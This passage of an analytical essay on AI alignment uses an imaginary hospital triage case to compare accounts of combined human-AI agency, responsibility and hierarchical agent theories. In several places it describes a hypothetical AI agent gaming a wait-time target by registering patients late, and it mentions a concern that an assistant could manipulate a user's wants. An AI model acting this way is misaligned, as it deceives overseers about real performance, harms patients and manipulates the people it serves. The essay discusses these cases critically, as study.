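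### What a halt would be waiting for

In a passage Großmann quotes, MIRI calls for stopping AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". If "solved" means proven for every possible situation, the halt would never end. The alternative is to accept evidence that is good enough for the stakes, but then somebody has to decide how good it must be.

Großmann warns that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures people already need. This is a fair criticism of anyone who puts off reforming institutions until alignment is solved. It applies less to a halt, which would take effect now and give councils and courts time to adapt. His second claim could even support a longer halt. If nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that might cause an irreversible catastrophe, one sensible response is not to build it. Yao lists limiting AI's capabilities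 among the options.

Leibo and colleagues see a practical obstacle to a halt, because people disagree about how much to give up now to prevent extinction, and every country benefits from the others' restraint whether or not it joins in. But their own theory suggests that a halt could be possible despite the disagreement about values, since rival states can sign the same treaty for different reasons, provided that inspections and penalties make it worth keeping.

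OpenAI has made a milder promise, to keep seeking technical solutions and "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves open who decides what is needed. Both proposals would be easier to test if, as Agarwal advises, anyone who calls a system safe enough stated which situations the evidence covers, how often the system may fail in them, and what the evidence leaves out. A treaty would also have to name the people who judge that evidence and give them the power to stop development again if the evidence no longer applies to a later system.

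## Four accounts of how human and AI agency combine

A rule about who may stop an AI system helps only if people can tell who is acting, which is hard when people and machines make a decision together. Philosophers, economists and engineers have described such decisions in four main ways, which lead to different conclusions about who acts, who is responsible and what needs aligning.

In an imaginary hospital, a 58-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with an aching jaw and nausea. A nurse measures her pulse and blood pressure and enters her symptoms. An AI system trained on past patients' records rates her as able to wait. Under the hospital's protocol, the rating stands unless the nurse overrules it and writes down a reason. The nurse thinks the woman looks grey, but eleven other people are waiting and "looks grey" doesn't seem like much of a reason, so she accepts the rating.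 An hour later the woman has a heart attack in the waiting room.

### AI as an extension of people

*Extended human agency* (Noller, 2024) argues that AI always receives its purposes from someone else and never sets its own. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that thinking can extend beyond the head, for example into a notebook that someone uses as a memory, and Noller applies this idea to action. But he considers AI more than a tool, because people do more than use it. Anyone who publishes text online may contribute to what an AI learns, and the text carries that person's purposes.

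On this account, people made the triage decision through the AI. Its rating carried the purposes of the clinicians who wrote the old records, the engineers who trained the system and the managers who bought it. Noller holds that people are ultimately responsible and distinguishes his view from theories in which people and machines share responsibility.

Josifović and Noller (2026), in *Agency and alignment*, want to align AI by fitting it into practices in which people give reasons and answer for what they do, with law as their model. They don't expect alignment to come from machines that absorb human values. Fitting AI into these practices requires what they call a "normative interface", a layer of design that connects the machine's behaviour to human norms. In the hospital, people would align the connection between the AI and nursing practice. The interface might show the nurse which symptoms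 lowered the rating, accept "looks grey" as a reason for overruling it, and record who decided.

This keeps responsibility with people but leaves open which people. Noller places it in both the choice of data and the training. Thousands of clinicians may have written the records, and most of them never heard of the AI. Calling them all responsible gives the woman's family nobody in particular to complain to.

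The account also fits poorly with AI that forms its own sub-goals. Suppose the hospital replaces the rating program with an AI agent that manages the whole department, and instructs it to keep the average recorded wait under 30 minutes. The recorded wait starts when a patient registers, so the agent registers people late. Noller could reply that the purpose came from the hospital and the agent only chose the means. But nobody at the hospital intended the late registrations, and knowing where the agent's purpose came from doesn't help managers predict what it will do next.

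List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares autonomous AI systems to adult children. Parents do much to make their children who they are, yet people don't normally hold parents responsible for what their adult children do. List argues that an AI system above some level of autonomy is likewise an agent distinct from its makers. The extension account is therefore a much better fit for a program that rates patients than for an agent that runs the department.

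### AI as somebody's agent

Economists have long used principal-agent theory to study cases in which a principal asks an agent with his own aims and information to act for her, as shareholders ask managers to run a company. Conflicting aims don't always cause trouble, because a principal who knows everything the agent knows can in theory write a contract that makes it in his interest to do what she wants. But an agent who shares her aims can still fail her if one of them lacks information that the other has. The nurse and the AI may both be looking for emergencies, but the AI has no information about the woman's grey skin, and the nurse doesn't know which pattern in the old records lowered the rating.

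LaCroix applies three concepts from this theory to AI. "Moral hazard" arises when the principal can't observe what the agent does, as when the nurse sees a rating but not how the program reached it. "Adverse selection" arises when the principal can't properly judge the agent beforehand. For example, the hospital may have bought the system because of test results from other hospitals with different patients. Under "non-verifiability", the principal may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court or regulator, for example because nobody can check a year later how grey the woman looked.

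LaCroix counts information as one of three sources of misalignment. Another is the objective, which has the same kind of gaps as the rewards that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared to contracts. LaCroix argues that an AI, unlike a human agent, has no inherent values that conflict with its principal's, so any conflict of aims comes from gaps in the objective.

The third source is the choice of principal. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive in a week and 50 of them have emergencies. On a cautious setting, the AI sends 200 people to the fast lane, including 48 of the emergencies. On a strict setting, it sends 100, including 43. The fast lane can treat only 100 people a week on time. A manager whose bonus depends on punctual treatment will prefer the strict setting, while the five additional emergency patients it leaves in the waiting room would prefer the cautious one. Which setting is aligned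 depends on whose interests count. LaCroix concludes that alignment is "always relative and always partial".

He separates "shareholders", who build, run, regulate or use a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. He expects the most serious misalignment where these are different people. The woman with the aching jaw, for example, never gave the AI an instruction but suffered from its mistake.

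On the delegation account, the AI produces the rating on somebody's behalf. The obvious people to hold responsible are those who delegated the decision and could have supervised it, here the hospital's managers more than the nurse. They would have to align the AI's objective with the aims of whichever principals they choose and make sure those principals can check its work.

LaCroix predicts that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an easy case, because it has a narrow target and few people have a direct stake in it. Boaz Barak has observed that more capable models have been better aligned. Both claims can be true, because Barak was partly measuring how well models follow their developers' specifications, and a model can get better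 at following one principal's specification while the number of people who disagree with that specification grows.

The main weakness of principal-agent theory here is that the hospital can't use it to decide who the principal should be. The theory can show that the manager and the patients want different settings, but choosing between them takes an argument about fairness or a political decision. LaCroix's definition is also very broad. He says that an alignment problem can arise whenever principal and agent have different information, but the hospital bought the AI because it detects patterns that nurses miss. Every AI worth buying would meet that condition. LaCroix can accept this, since he wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. But then an information gap gives the hospital a reason to look for a problem without showing that there is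 one.

LaCroix's claim that an AI has only the values people program into it is also doubtful if, as MIRI argues, developers can't check which goals their training has produced. An AI may then be more like a human employee, who brings her own aims to the job, than he allows.

### The nurse and the AI as one system

During the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the operators were confused about what was happening inside the plant, and existing safety theories couldn't explain why. The accident influenced the researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who proposed in 1983 that engineers should analyse the people and technology that do mental work together as a single unit, a "joint cognitive system". Researchers in this tradition prefer to watch people at work instead of testing them in a laboratory, and they study tools as simple as the "bed book" in an intensive care unit.

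The French sociologist Bruno Latour reached a similar idea in a different way in the 1990s. He thought that a person holding a gun is a new actor with new possibilities. For example, someone who only wanted to hurt an enemy may end up killing him. Latour therefore rejected both sides' claims in arguments about gun control, that guns kill people and that people kill people.

On this account, the nurse and the AI together sent the woman to the waiting room. The nurse alone would probably have called a doctor, and the AI alone can't send patients anywhere. Having to justify each disagreement in writing also makes the nurse a different decision-maker from a nurse with a clipboard. If she sees 20 patients an hour, she has three minutes for each, so writing a three-minute explanation takes all the time she has for another patient.

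The target of alignment is therefore how the nurse and the AI work together. The hospital could let nurses overrule a rating by pressing one button, or ask for the nurse's opinion before showing her the AI's. Either change might have saved the woman without retraining the AI, though only experiments can show how well such pairs perform. The idea is close to the Tavistock researchers' principle of joint optimisation, with a nurse and a program in place of miners and a conveyor belt.

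The joint account makes blame hard to assign. A court can fine a hospital and a regulator can suspend a nurse, but neither can punish a nurse and a program as a single agent. Parks, writing about teams of people and AI, observes that traditional accounts of agency assume one rational subject who forms an intention, carries it out and bears responsibility for the result. If that assumption doesn't hold for the pair, responsibility may disappear, or it may fall on the nurse because only she has a licence that can be suspended.

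Hollnagel and Woods's followers can answer that they are trying to explain failures, which doesn't require finding a culprit. That is a good answer for someone redesigning the triage desk, but it doesn't help the woman's family, who want to know who owes them an apology or compensation. The joint account therefore needs a separate theory of responsibility, such as the theory of group agents.

### The hospital as an agent

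The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right. According to List, an agent must have states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like them to be, and it must be able to act on both. A hospital can meet these conditions through its records, targets and staff. List also argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as having goals, which is a provisional reason to think that they do have goals. A crowd of pedestrians or a group of striking workers doesn't qualify as an agent, because its members' individual intentions are enough to explain what it does.

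List suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. On this account, the hospital itself sent the woman to wait, and the nurse, the AI and the protocol were the parts it used to decide.

This would be only a manner of speaking if the hospital's judgements were always a simple tally of its members' judgements. But they can't always be. Suppose that after the heart attack, the hospital has the nurse, a doctor and the AI vote on doubtful cases. They consider two statements:

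- $p$: the patient's symptoms may come from her heart.
- $q$: the patient is getting worse.

The new protocol gives a patient a bed immediately if and only if both are true. The team votes on the next patient as follows.

| | $p$ | $q$ | $p$ and $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctor | yes | no | no |
| AI | no | yes | no |
| Majority | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts $p$, accepts $q$ and rejects "$p$ and $q$". This is called the discursive dilemma. If the hospital goes by the votes on the two statements, the patient gets a bed, although the doctor and the AI both think she doesn't qualify. If it goes by the votes on the conclusion, she waits, although the hospital has recorded that she meets both conditions. Three voters can answer the two questions in $4^3 = 64$ ways, and six of these produce the conflict. If every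 combination is equally likely, the conflict arises in about 9% of cases, so a busy hospital would meet it often.

With three conditions, the hospital can even reach a conclusion that nobody on the team accepts. Suppose the nurse doubts only the first condition, the doctor only the second and the AI only the third. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the patient gets a bed, yet all three members think she fails one of them. List cites mathematical results showing that a group usually can't stay consistent if it settles each question from its members' opinions on that question alone.

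The dilemma also affects what the hospital has to align. Any of the three voters could be well informed and well motivated, and the hospital's decision would still depend on the rule for combining their votes. Who controls a voter matters as well. If the AI's maker retrains it to say yes to $p$, the majority accepts "$p$ and $q$" and the patient gets a bed under either rule. A hospital that votes on conclusions would thus reverse its decision because of a software update, even though no member of staff had changed her mind. (Formal theories of composite agents try to describe such dependence more generally.)

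### Who answers for the harm?

List uses a ferry disaster to explain why individual blame may not be enough. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. If a single person had done what the company did, people would have held that person responsible.

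In List's view, people are responsible for what a group does only if they knowingly carried out the decision, authorised it or designed the organisation. At the hospital, the nurse carried out the decision, the board approved the AI, and somebody wrote the protocol. Each may have made only a small mistake, or none, so their combined responsibility could fall far short of what people would assign to one doctor who ignored a heart attack. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that holding the organisation itself responsible may close this gap, and that this supports civil and even criminal liability for corporations.

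List tentatively extends the argument to AI, suggesting that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or somebody has arranged to take over the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, since it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that transferring liability makes sense only under existing norms for holding groups responsible, so AI doesn't call for new ones. Da Silva's answer is more practical for the hospital, because it already has insurance, lawyers and an operating licence, while the AI has no assets to pay compensation with.

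But the group account can also leave nobody to blame. If the hospital votes on three conditions and something goes wrong, the nurse, the doctor and the AI's maker can each point to a recorded doubt. The hospital pays a fine, perhaps from money meant for future patients, and everyone keeps their job. A fine works only if it gives somebody with power over the protocol a reason to change it. List wants group responsibility to add to individual responsibility, not replace it, but the people who authorised the protocol may find it convenient to let the hospital take the blame.

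Mixed groups raise a further difficulty. List points out that people make up a group, whereas they usually only design and deploy an AI. Once the AI has a vote, part of the hospital's judgement comes from a member that may not be responsible for anything. Whether a mixed group of people and AI can be blameworthy is unsettled, and was the subject of David Storrs-Fox's opening talk at the University of Oxford's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025). Not everyone starts from group agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the research of Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist who studies how individuals come to coordinate their intentions.

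### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about a version of this question. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told *The New York Times* in February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

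Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to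 ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks may be consistent with his reply, because a life-critical decision can still be a particular task.

Triage is a useful test of the distinction because lives depend on it. Suppose the hospital removes the nurse's power to overrule the AI because the AI has made fewer mistakes. On the extension account, one could say that the hospital has handed nothing over, since the AI still serves the hospital's purposes. On the delegation account, the hospital has handed over a decision it can take back, and the important question is whether it can still tell when it should. On the group account, the hospital still makes the decision, but an outside company now supplies the only vote.

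If the joint account is right, the handover may have happened earlier. If explaining a disagreement takes too long, nurses may accept nearly every rating even though the protocol still gives them the final say. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science as AI takes on more of the work. People could then keep all their formal powers but have little idea how to use them.

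Amodei's distinction works well for a single patient, because rating her is a task. But whoever chooses between the cautious and strict settings decides which patients will bear the risk of a mistake. An AI that chose the setting for every hospital in a country would be making health policy, even if its makers described the work as many tasks. Amodei's principles seem to require people to choose the setting through a legitimate process and let the AI apply it. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he wants governments, society, companies and individuals to share decisions about AI's autonomy, depending on the application. That fits LaCroix's view that an AI has many principals, but it doesn't settle what happens when they disagree.

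The choice of account can also suit a company's interests. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating that AI should be "just a tool" without changing what they build. If people accept that description, they may hold the tool's users responsible and overlook its maker. Calling increasingly autonomous work a "task" can also be convenient for Anthropic, which sells systems that do such work. Neither "tool" nor "task" identifies who can detect a mistake and correct it in time.

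A law requiring a human to make every triage decision would face the same difficulty. The imaginary hospital could formally comply, because the nurse accepted the rating. To find out whether she had any real control, an inspector would have to check how often nurses overrule ratings they believe are wrong, and what consequences they face for doing so.

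## What a model of combined agency would have to show

The extension, delegation, joint and group accounts give different answers about who sent the woman with the aching jaw to the waiting room, and the hospital's records fit all four. A mathematical theory of agents could rule out some of these accounts if it let someone observe the nurse, the AI and the hospital, identify which of them behave as agents, and predict how each will change the others. Some alignment researchers want such a theory because existing mathematics describes agents side by side but not how a whole relates to the agents inside it.

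### Vertical game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, such as cooperation, threats and betrayal between firms or countries. In 2022 the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group called this tradition "horizontal" because its players are all on the same level. The group wanted a "vertical game theory" for the relation between a composite agent and its parts. A cult, for example, may become better at pursuing its goals as its followers become worse at pursuing their own. A sales team and its company may compete for the loyalty of the same employees. A game theorist can model the team and the company as two players, but that game leaves out the fact that the team is part of the company.

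The Prague group uses the term "alignment interface" for the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI or a company and a government. Researchers usually study one interface and assume that they can treat the others separately, but the group expects the problems to affect each other strongly. For instance, an AI that is good at persuading people could serve its operator faithfully and still transform a country's politics.

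A commenter on the announcement replied with what they called the reigning orthodoxy, that the interface between developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than any other. If that is right, researchers may have more urgent work than inventing a vertical game theory. But even if that interface is the hardest problem, solving it could still depend on solving the others.

### Kulveit's requirements

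*Hierarchical Agency* (2024) sets out what the missing theory should contain. It is a conversation between Jan Kulveit, who leads the Prague group, and Anthropic's model Claude. Kulveit starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. This often works for a corporation but not for a crowd in a shopping centre. Kulveit wants a theory for cases where it works on two levels at once, as with a corporation and its employees. He says he has no satisfactory answer to what makes a collection of agents a real agent.

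His main requirement is that the theory use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so that combining agents produces another agent. A hospital that consists of nurses, doctors and software can then itself be a member of a hospital chain, and the same equations apply again. A theory that starts with agents who vote and ends with a contract does not meet this requirement, because the contract cannot be one of the voters at the next level.

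Kulveit also wants the levels to be able to hold different beliefs. The hospital may have recorded that the woman can wait, while the nurse thinks she looks grey. And one level should be able to have goals about another, as when a corporation wants more loyal employees because loyalty helps it achieve another goal.

Kulveit hopes for a breakthrough like game theory. Before the mathematician John von Neumann and others formalised conflict and cooperation, knowledge about them was scattered across military strategy, gambling and ethics, and Kulveit suspects that few people thought mathematics could help. Most ambitiously, he hopes for a theory that can express ideas such as kindness between a whole and its parts. Some people run what he calls an "internal dictatorship", suppressing many of their motives, while others look for arrangements that accommodate all their motives. An AI's training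 may likewise produce one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness, and how conflicts between them are resolved could affect what the AI ends up valuing.

The people an AI serves have inner conflicts too. In the Prague group's simple model, a principal $H$ has parts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that want different things, and a rule $\Sigma$, such as voting, that combines their wants. Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette tonight and also wants to be healthy at seventy. An assistant could follow what she asks for at the moment, what she would choose after reflection, or some compromise, and each could reasonably count as alignment with her. The assistant could also make its job easier by talking her out of one of the wants. The group thinks that some definitions of alignment would give a successfully aligned AI a reason to do this, and that such pressure on people could be dangerous.

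### Game theory, voting and prediction

Standard game theory satisfies few of Kulveit's requirements, because it usually treats players, coalitions and games as different kinds of object. Some economists have added the group as a second level of agency. *Team Agency and Conditional Games*, by Hofmeyr and Ross, builds on Michael Bacharach's theory of "team reasoning". It discusses reasons to accept that people sometimes act for their own benefit and sometimes for the benefit of a group they temporarily identify with.

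A standard example is a game in which two people each choose left or right without talking. Both get 10 if they both choose left, 5 if they both choose right, and nothing if they choose differently. A player who asks "What should I do?" can conclude only that it depends on the other player, since right is the best choice if the other player chooses right. A player who asks "What should we do?" chooses left. Reasoning at the team level therefore yields a prediction that individual reasoning doesn't. But this team exists only in the way its members think. It has no beliefs that differ from theirs, and it can't set out to make them more loyal.

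Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, turns individual preferences into a collective one. The result can be surprising, as with the hospital team that accepts two statements but rejects their combination. But influence runs only upwards, from the voters to the result. In models of markets it runs both ways, since traders move prices and prices change what traders do. The Prague group finds these models too narrow in the interactions they allow. An employer can indoctrinate people, for example, and a model in which influence runs through prices can't represent that.

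Kulveit finds active inference, a theory from neuroscience, more promising. He explained it to Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. The theory starts from the idea that a brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and mainly processes the errors. If someone expects to be holding a cup of tea and isn't, they can remove the error by revising the prediction or by picking up the cup. Active inference therefore treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the gap between prediction and sensation.

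On its own, this would produce an animal that looks for a predictable environment and does nothing useful there. The theory therefore adds "fixed priors", expectations that experience can't revise. Suppose the brain expects a body temperature of 37°C and senses 36°C. It can't lower that expectation, so the error lasts until the person warms up. Over time, the person also learns to expect to wear a sweater outdoors in winter, and that expectation works like a goal.

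This approach is attractive for a theory of composite agents because it treats both goals and beliefs as roughly beliefs, and because predictions pass both up and down between levels. A company that wanted loyal staff would expect them to be loyal, keep expecting it even when they were disloyal, and act until they met the expectation.

Filan raised a difficulty about the direction of fit. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, but when a desire doesn't match, the world should. Someone who expects to see a cup in her hand shouldn't be satisfied by a picture of one. The same problem arises in organisations. The imaginary AI agent that registered patients late, to keep recorded waits under 30 minutes, removed the error without shortening anybody's wait. To predict whether a hospital will treat patients faster or falsify its records, an analyst needs to know which of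 the hospital's expectations are fixed. Evolution supplied the fixed priors of animals, but a hospital's might lie in its charter, its budget or its managers' bonuses. An analyst who can choose among these after the fact can explain almost anything the hospital does.

Kulveit is fairly cautious about the theory. He told Filan that neuroscientists largely accept its account of perception but still dispute its account of action. He compared its unfinished mathematics to quantum physics in the 1920s. He also wasn't sure whether attempts to extend the theory to all living things go too far.

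### Two coins

A reviewer of Kulveit's post, apparently the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, proposed a small model of when several agents count as one. The reviewer called it "extremely simplistic", but it is precise enough to check.

An agent picks a decision $d$ from a set $D$. The world is in some state $w$ from a set $W$, and a known process $G$ turns the decision and the state into an outcome $o$, possibly with some randomness. The agent's belief $\zeta(d)$ gives the probability of each state if the agent decides $d$, and its utility $u(o)$ measures how much it likes each outcome. A decision $d^*$ shows intent if there is *some* belief and *some* utility for which $d^*$ is the only decision that maximises

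$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \zeta(d),\; o \sim G(d,w)}\,[u(o)].$$

This expression is the average utility the agent expects from $d$. It is enough that some belief and utility would make the decision uniquely best, so nobody has to know what the agent really believes or wants.

Now suppose two players each have a coin. Each can show heads, show tails or toss the coin, and the outcome is the pair of faces. For each player, the other's choice is part of the world. Anna scores a point if the faces match, and she thinks Ben can read her well enough to show the opposite of any face she picks, but can't predict a toss. She expects 0 from heads, 0 from tails and ½ from tossing, so tossing is uniquely best and shows intent. Ben's toss also shows intent if he wants the faces to differ and thinks Anna can copy any face he picks but can't predict a toss.

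To treat the two players as a single agent, the model asks whether some utility makes "both toss" the pair's only best decision. Tossing both coins makes all four outcomes equally likely, so the pair expects

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,[\,u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)\,].$$

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the pair could always do at least as well by choosing one of the four outcomes. The pair has no intent, although each player does. The four certain outcomes are the corners of a tetrahedron, and two tosses put the pair at its centre. When the world has only one possible state, a decision shows intent only if it lies at an exposed point of the shape formed by all the available results and their mixtures. Here, the exposed points are the corners.

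Each player can have intent in all nine of the pair's possible decisions, but the pair has intent only in the four where nobody tosses. This is a definite answer to the question Kulveit left open.

It is often the wrong answer. If Anna and Ben are strangers in different cities who each happen to show heads, the pair counts as having collective intent, because a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for everything else makes their joint decision uniquely best. By the same reasoning, Kulveit's crowd in the shopping centre would count as a collective agent, because if a thousand shoppers each walk into a shop of their choice, an analyst can assign a utility of 1 to exactly that arrangement. A better version could require one simple utility to explain many decisions, so that an analyst couldn't invent a new one each time.

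The two tossers' lack of intent as a pair also depends on whom the analyst includes. Anna has a reason to toss only because she has somebody else to outwit, and the pair has nobody outside it. If a third person tried to guess both faces, and a correct guess cost the pair money, tossing both coins could be the pair's uniquely best decision. Whether a group has intent can therefore depend on its surroundings as much as on its members. The reviewer thought a full theory would first need a much better account of single agents.

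### Coalitions, and processes that nobody runs

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, agrees with much of Kulveit's aim but prefers the term "coalitional agency". He points out that a theory can be hierarchical and still describe three layers that each do something different. Coalitions, however, normally contain smaller coalitions. For example, Western civilisation contains countries, which contain provinces, and political alliances contain factions. "Coalitional" therefore fits better with Kulveit's requirement that the same theory apply at every level.

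One critic doubts that agents tend to be made of sub-agents as generally as Ngo suggests. Ngo cites animals, which are made of cells, as an example. The critic answers that cells stay small for a physical reason. If a cell doubles in width, its volume grows eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so each unit of volume has half as much surface through which to take in food and get rid of waste. Computer engineers don't face this constraint, and transistors aren't agents. The critic argues that in a language model, agency first appears at the top level. If so, biology is weak evidence about how AI systems will be built. The objection has little bearing on companies, whose parts plainly are agents.

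Some outcomes may be explainable without a collective agent. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single human or machine agency being the cause. In some of them, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Competition pushes each company to produce more, whoever owns it.

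Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", as quoted in the announcement of Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*. He gives wars and economies as examples. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says analysts should explain such outcomes by roles, such as producer and consumer, and by whether there are monopolies, unions or captured regulators. The cuttermen on the divided coal face are a small example, because different men paid by the yard would probably have left coal behind too.

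Christiano replied by imagining one company in the web whose AI is aligned with its shareholders. This company would also automate fully, trade with the others and produce at close to maximum efficiency, so it has no reason to fall behind its competitors. He asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If it never would, the disaster seems to require companies with misaligned AI, which is the familiar technical problem.

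The reply is strong against a story in which competition simply defeats aligned companies, but weaker when companies harm each other's shareholders. Suppose each of 100 companies can adopt a process that earns its own shareholders 10 and costs every company's shareholders 1, including its own. Each company gains 9 for its shareholders by adopting the process, whatever the others do. If all of them adopt it, each company's shareholders earn 10 and lose 100, which leaves them 90 worse off even though no company betrayed its shareholders. Christiano could answer that aligned companies would agree on a rule against the process, since all their shareholders want one, and that capable AI should make such agreements easier. The dispute is then about whether the companies would agree in time and whether anybody would enforce the rule.

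This example shows that a model of combined agency has to allow for groups that are not agents. Describing the 100 companies as one agent that wants to impoverish its owners would add no predictions beyond those that follow from the table of gains and losses. Ordinary horizontal game theory already covers the example, so the example isn't evidence that a vertical game theory is needed.

### One company, several verdicts

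*Taxonomy of agents*, a research agenda on how different fields define agents, claims that the same AI company can count as aligned or misaligned depending on the observer's model of agency. Its starting point is that fields use different mathematics to describe the same behaviour. One example it gives is bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. Some cells sacrifice themselves and others act rather like scouts. This resembles military strategy, but evolutionary biologists model the bacteria with simple reactive rules and no planning.

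The agenda then describes a hypothetical company that is fully automated. An economist calls it aligned because it obeys regulations and maximises shareholder value. A decision theorist agrees because it pursues its stated objective. A researcher who studies cooperation sees the company contributing to a dangerous race with its rivals. To a biologist, it resembles a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but could be destroyed by one disease.

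Most of this disagreement has little to do with agency. The economist and the cooperation researcher can use the same model of the company and still disagree, because the economist compares its behaviour with what shareholders want and the cooperation researcher compares it with what society needs. LaCroix's point that alignment is relative to a principal already accounts for that difference. The biologist's verdict isn't obviously about alignment, since a company can serve its principal perfectly and still be fragile.

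The claim is more convincing when observers agree on the target but draw the boundary differently. A commenter on the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement noted that people can describe a three-layer neural network as one agent, or as three agents passing messages to each other, without changing how it learns. An analyst can also choose where to draw the boundary of the automated company. If the analyst counts the owners as part of the company, their decision to ignore a safety warning is a failure of the company. If not, the company may have done exactly what its principals wanted.

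### Five tests

These difficulties suggest what an analyst should be able to do with a useful model of combined agency:

- decide when a whole counts as an agent, and when it is only a crowd or a process;
- predict behaviour of the whole that comparable models of the parts miss;
- define what it means for the whole to be aligned, given a target and a principal;
- trace influence in both directions, from the parts to the whole and back;
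- measure these things well enough that another analyst with the same data would reach the same answers.

The test about prediction needs the word "comparable" because a perfect model of every nurse, doctor and program would predict everything the hospital does, so the comparison is fair only between models of similar complexity. Suppose one model treats the hospital as a single agent and assigns a probability of 0.8 to what the hospital does in each of ten new cases, while a model of its separate parts assigns 0.6. The likelihood ratio over the ten cases is $(0.8/0.6)^{10}$, or about 18 to 1, in favour of the single-agent model.

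To trace the influence, the hospital could change its protocol and record how the nurses' judgements change, then bring in different nurses and see whether the protocol changes. If new nurses, new managers and a new AI all leave the results the same, the hospital contains one of Critch's processes.

The list leaves out Kulveit's requirement that every level use the same kind of object, because meeting it is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the five tests. A model could pass them all while using different mathematics for nurses and hospitals. Using the same kind of object would still make a theory more elegant and easier to apply to a hospital chain or a whole health service.

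| | When is the whole an agent? | New predictions | Alignment of the whole | Both directions | Measurable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory with team reasoning | Partly, when members identify with the team | Yes, in simple games | Partly, through the team's utility | No | Yes, in simple games |
| Social choice | No | Partly, for voting rules | Partly, through fairness conditions | No | Yes, if votes are recorded |
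| Active inference | Partly | Not shown for organisations | No | Yes, in principle | Not yet for organisations |
| Two-coin model | Yes, but it admits crowds | No | No | No | Only in tiny examples |
| Coalitional agency | No clear rule | Not shown | No | Partly | No |
| Agent-agnostic processes | No, since they explain outcomes without one | Yes, in principle | No | Partly | In principle, by replacing agents |

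None of the six theories passes every test, and the ones that allow influence in both directions are the ones nobody yet knows how to measure in an organisation. The theories do worst in the alignment column, because most of them describe what agents do and, like principal-agent theory, leave open whose interests a hospital should serve. A model could still help by showing how far the hospital's goals are from a chosen target. To do that, it would have to identify the hospital's goals separately from its managers' goals, which team reasoning and voting theory do only in simple cases.

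### Objections to the search

Kulveit expects the first AI with general human-level ability to be a composite, much as a human mind is. A commenter on his post replied that a human mind is a poor example, because the idea that it consists of several agents is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter expects coming AI systems to have components with different abilities, but none that it would be useful to describe as an agent, since components such as a program's memory or web browser don't want anything.

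This objection could well be right about the inside of a single model, but it doesn't affect companies or teams of AI agents, where each member can pursue a goal by itself. Those cases matter more for sociotechnical alignment, so there would still be plenty for the theory to explain if Kulveit were wrong about minds.

The same commenter asked whether the main question is simply whether the agent at the top is aligned. Kulveit answered that the "top" level in his sense need not be the most powerful. A university's Tea Appreciation Society is a composite agent, but a weak one that its members can easily ignore. Likewise, if an AI company's agents do most of the work and its managers understand little of it, the company's good official goals are weak evidence of what it will do.

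A further objection is that people rarely understand complex systems through a single formalism. Economists, political scientists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of their subjects and combine many tools to understand the whole. Another commenter gave a similar warning from physics, where rules that work at a small scale can fail at a larger one. If this is also true of composite agents, Kulveit is wrong to demand the same mathematics at every level.

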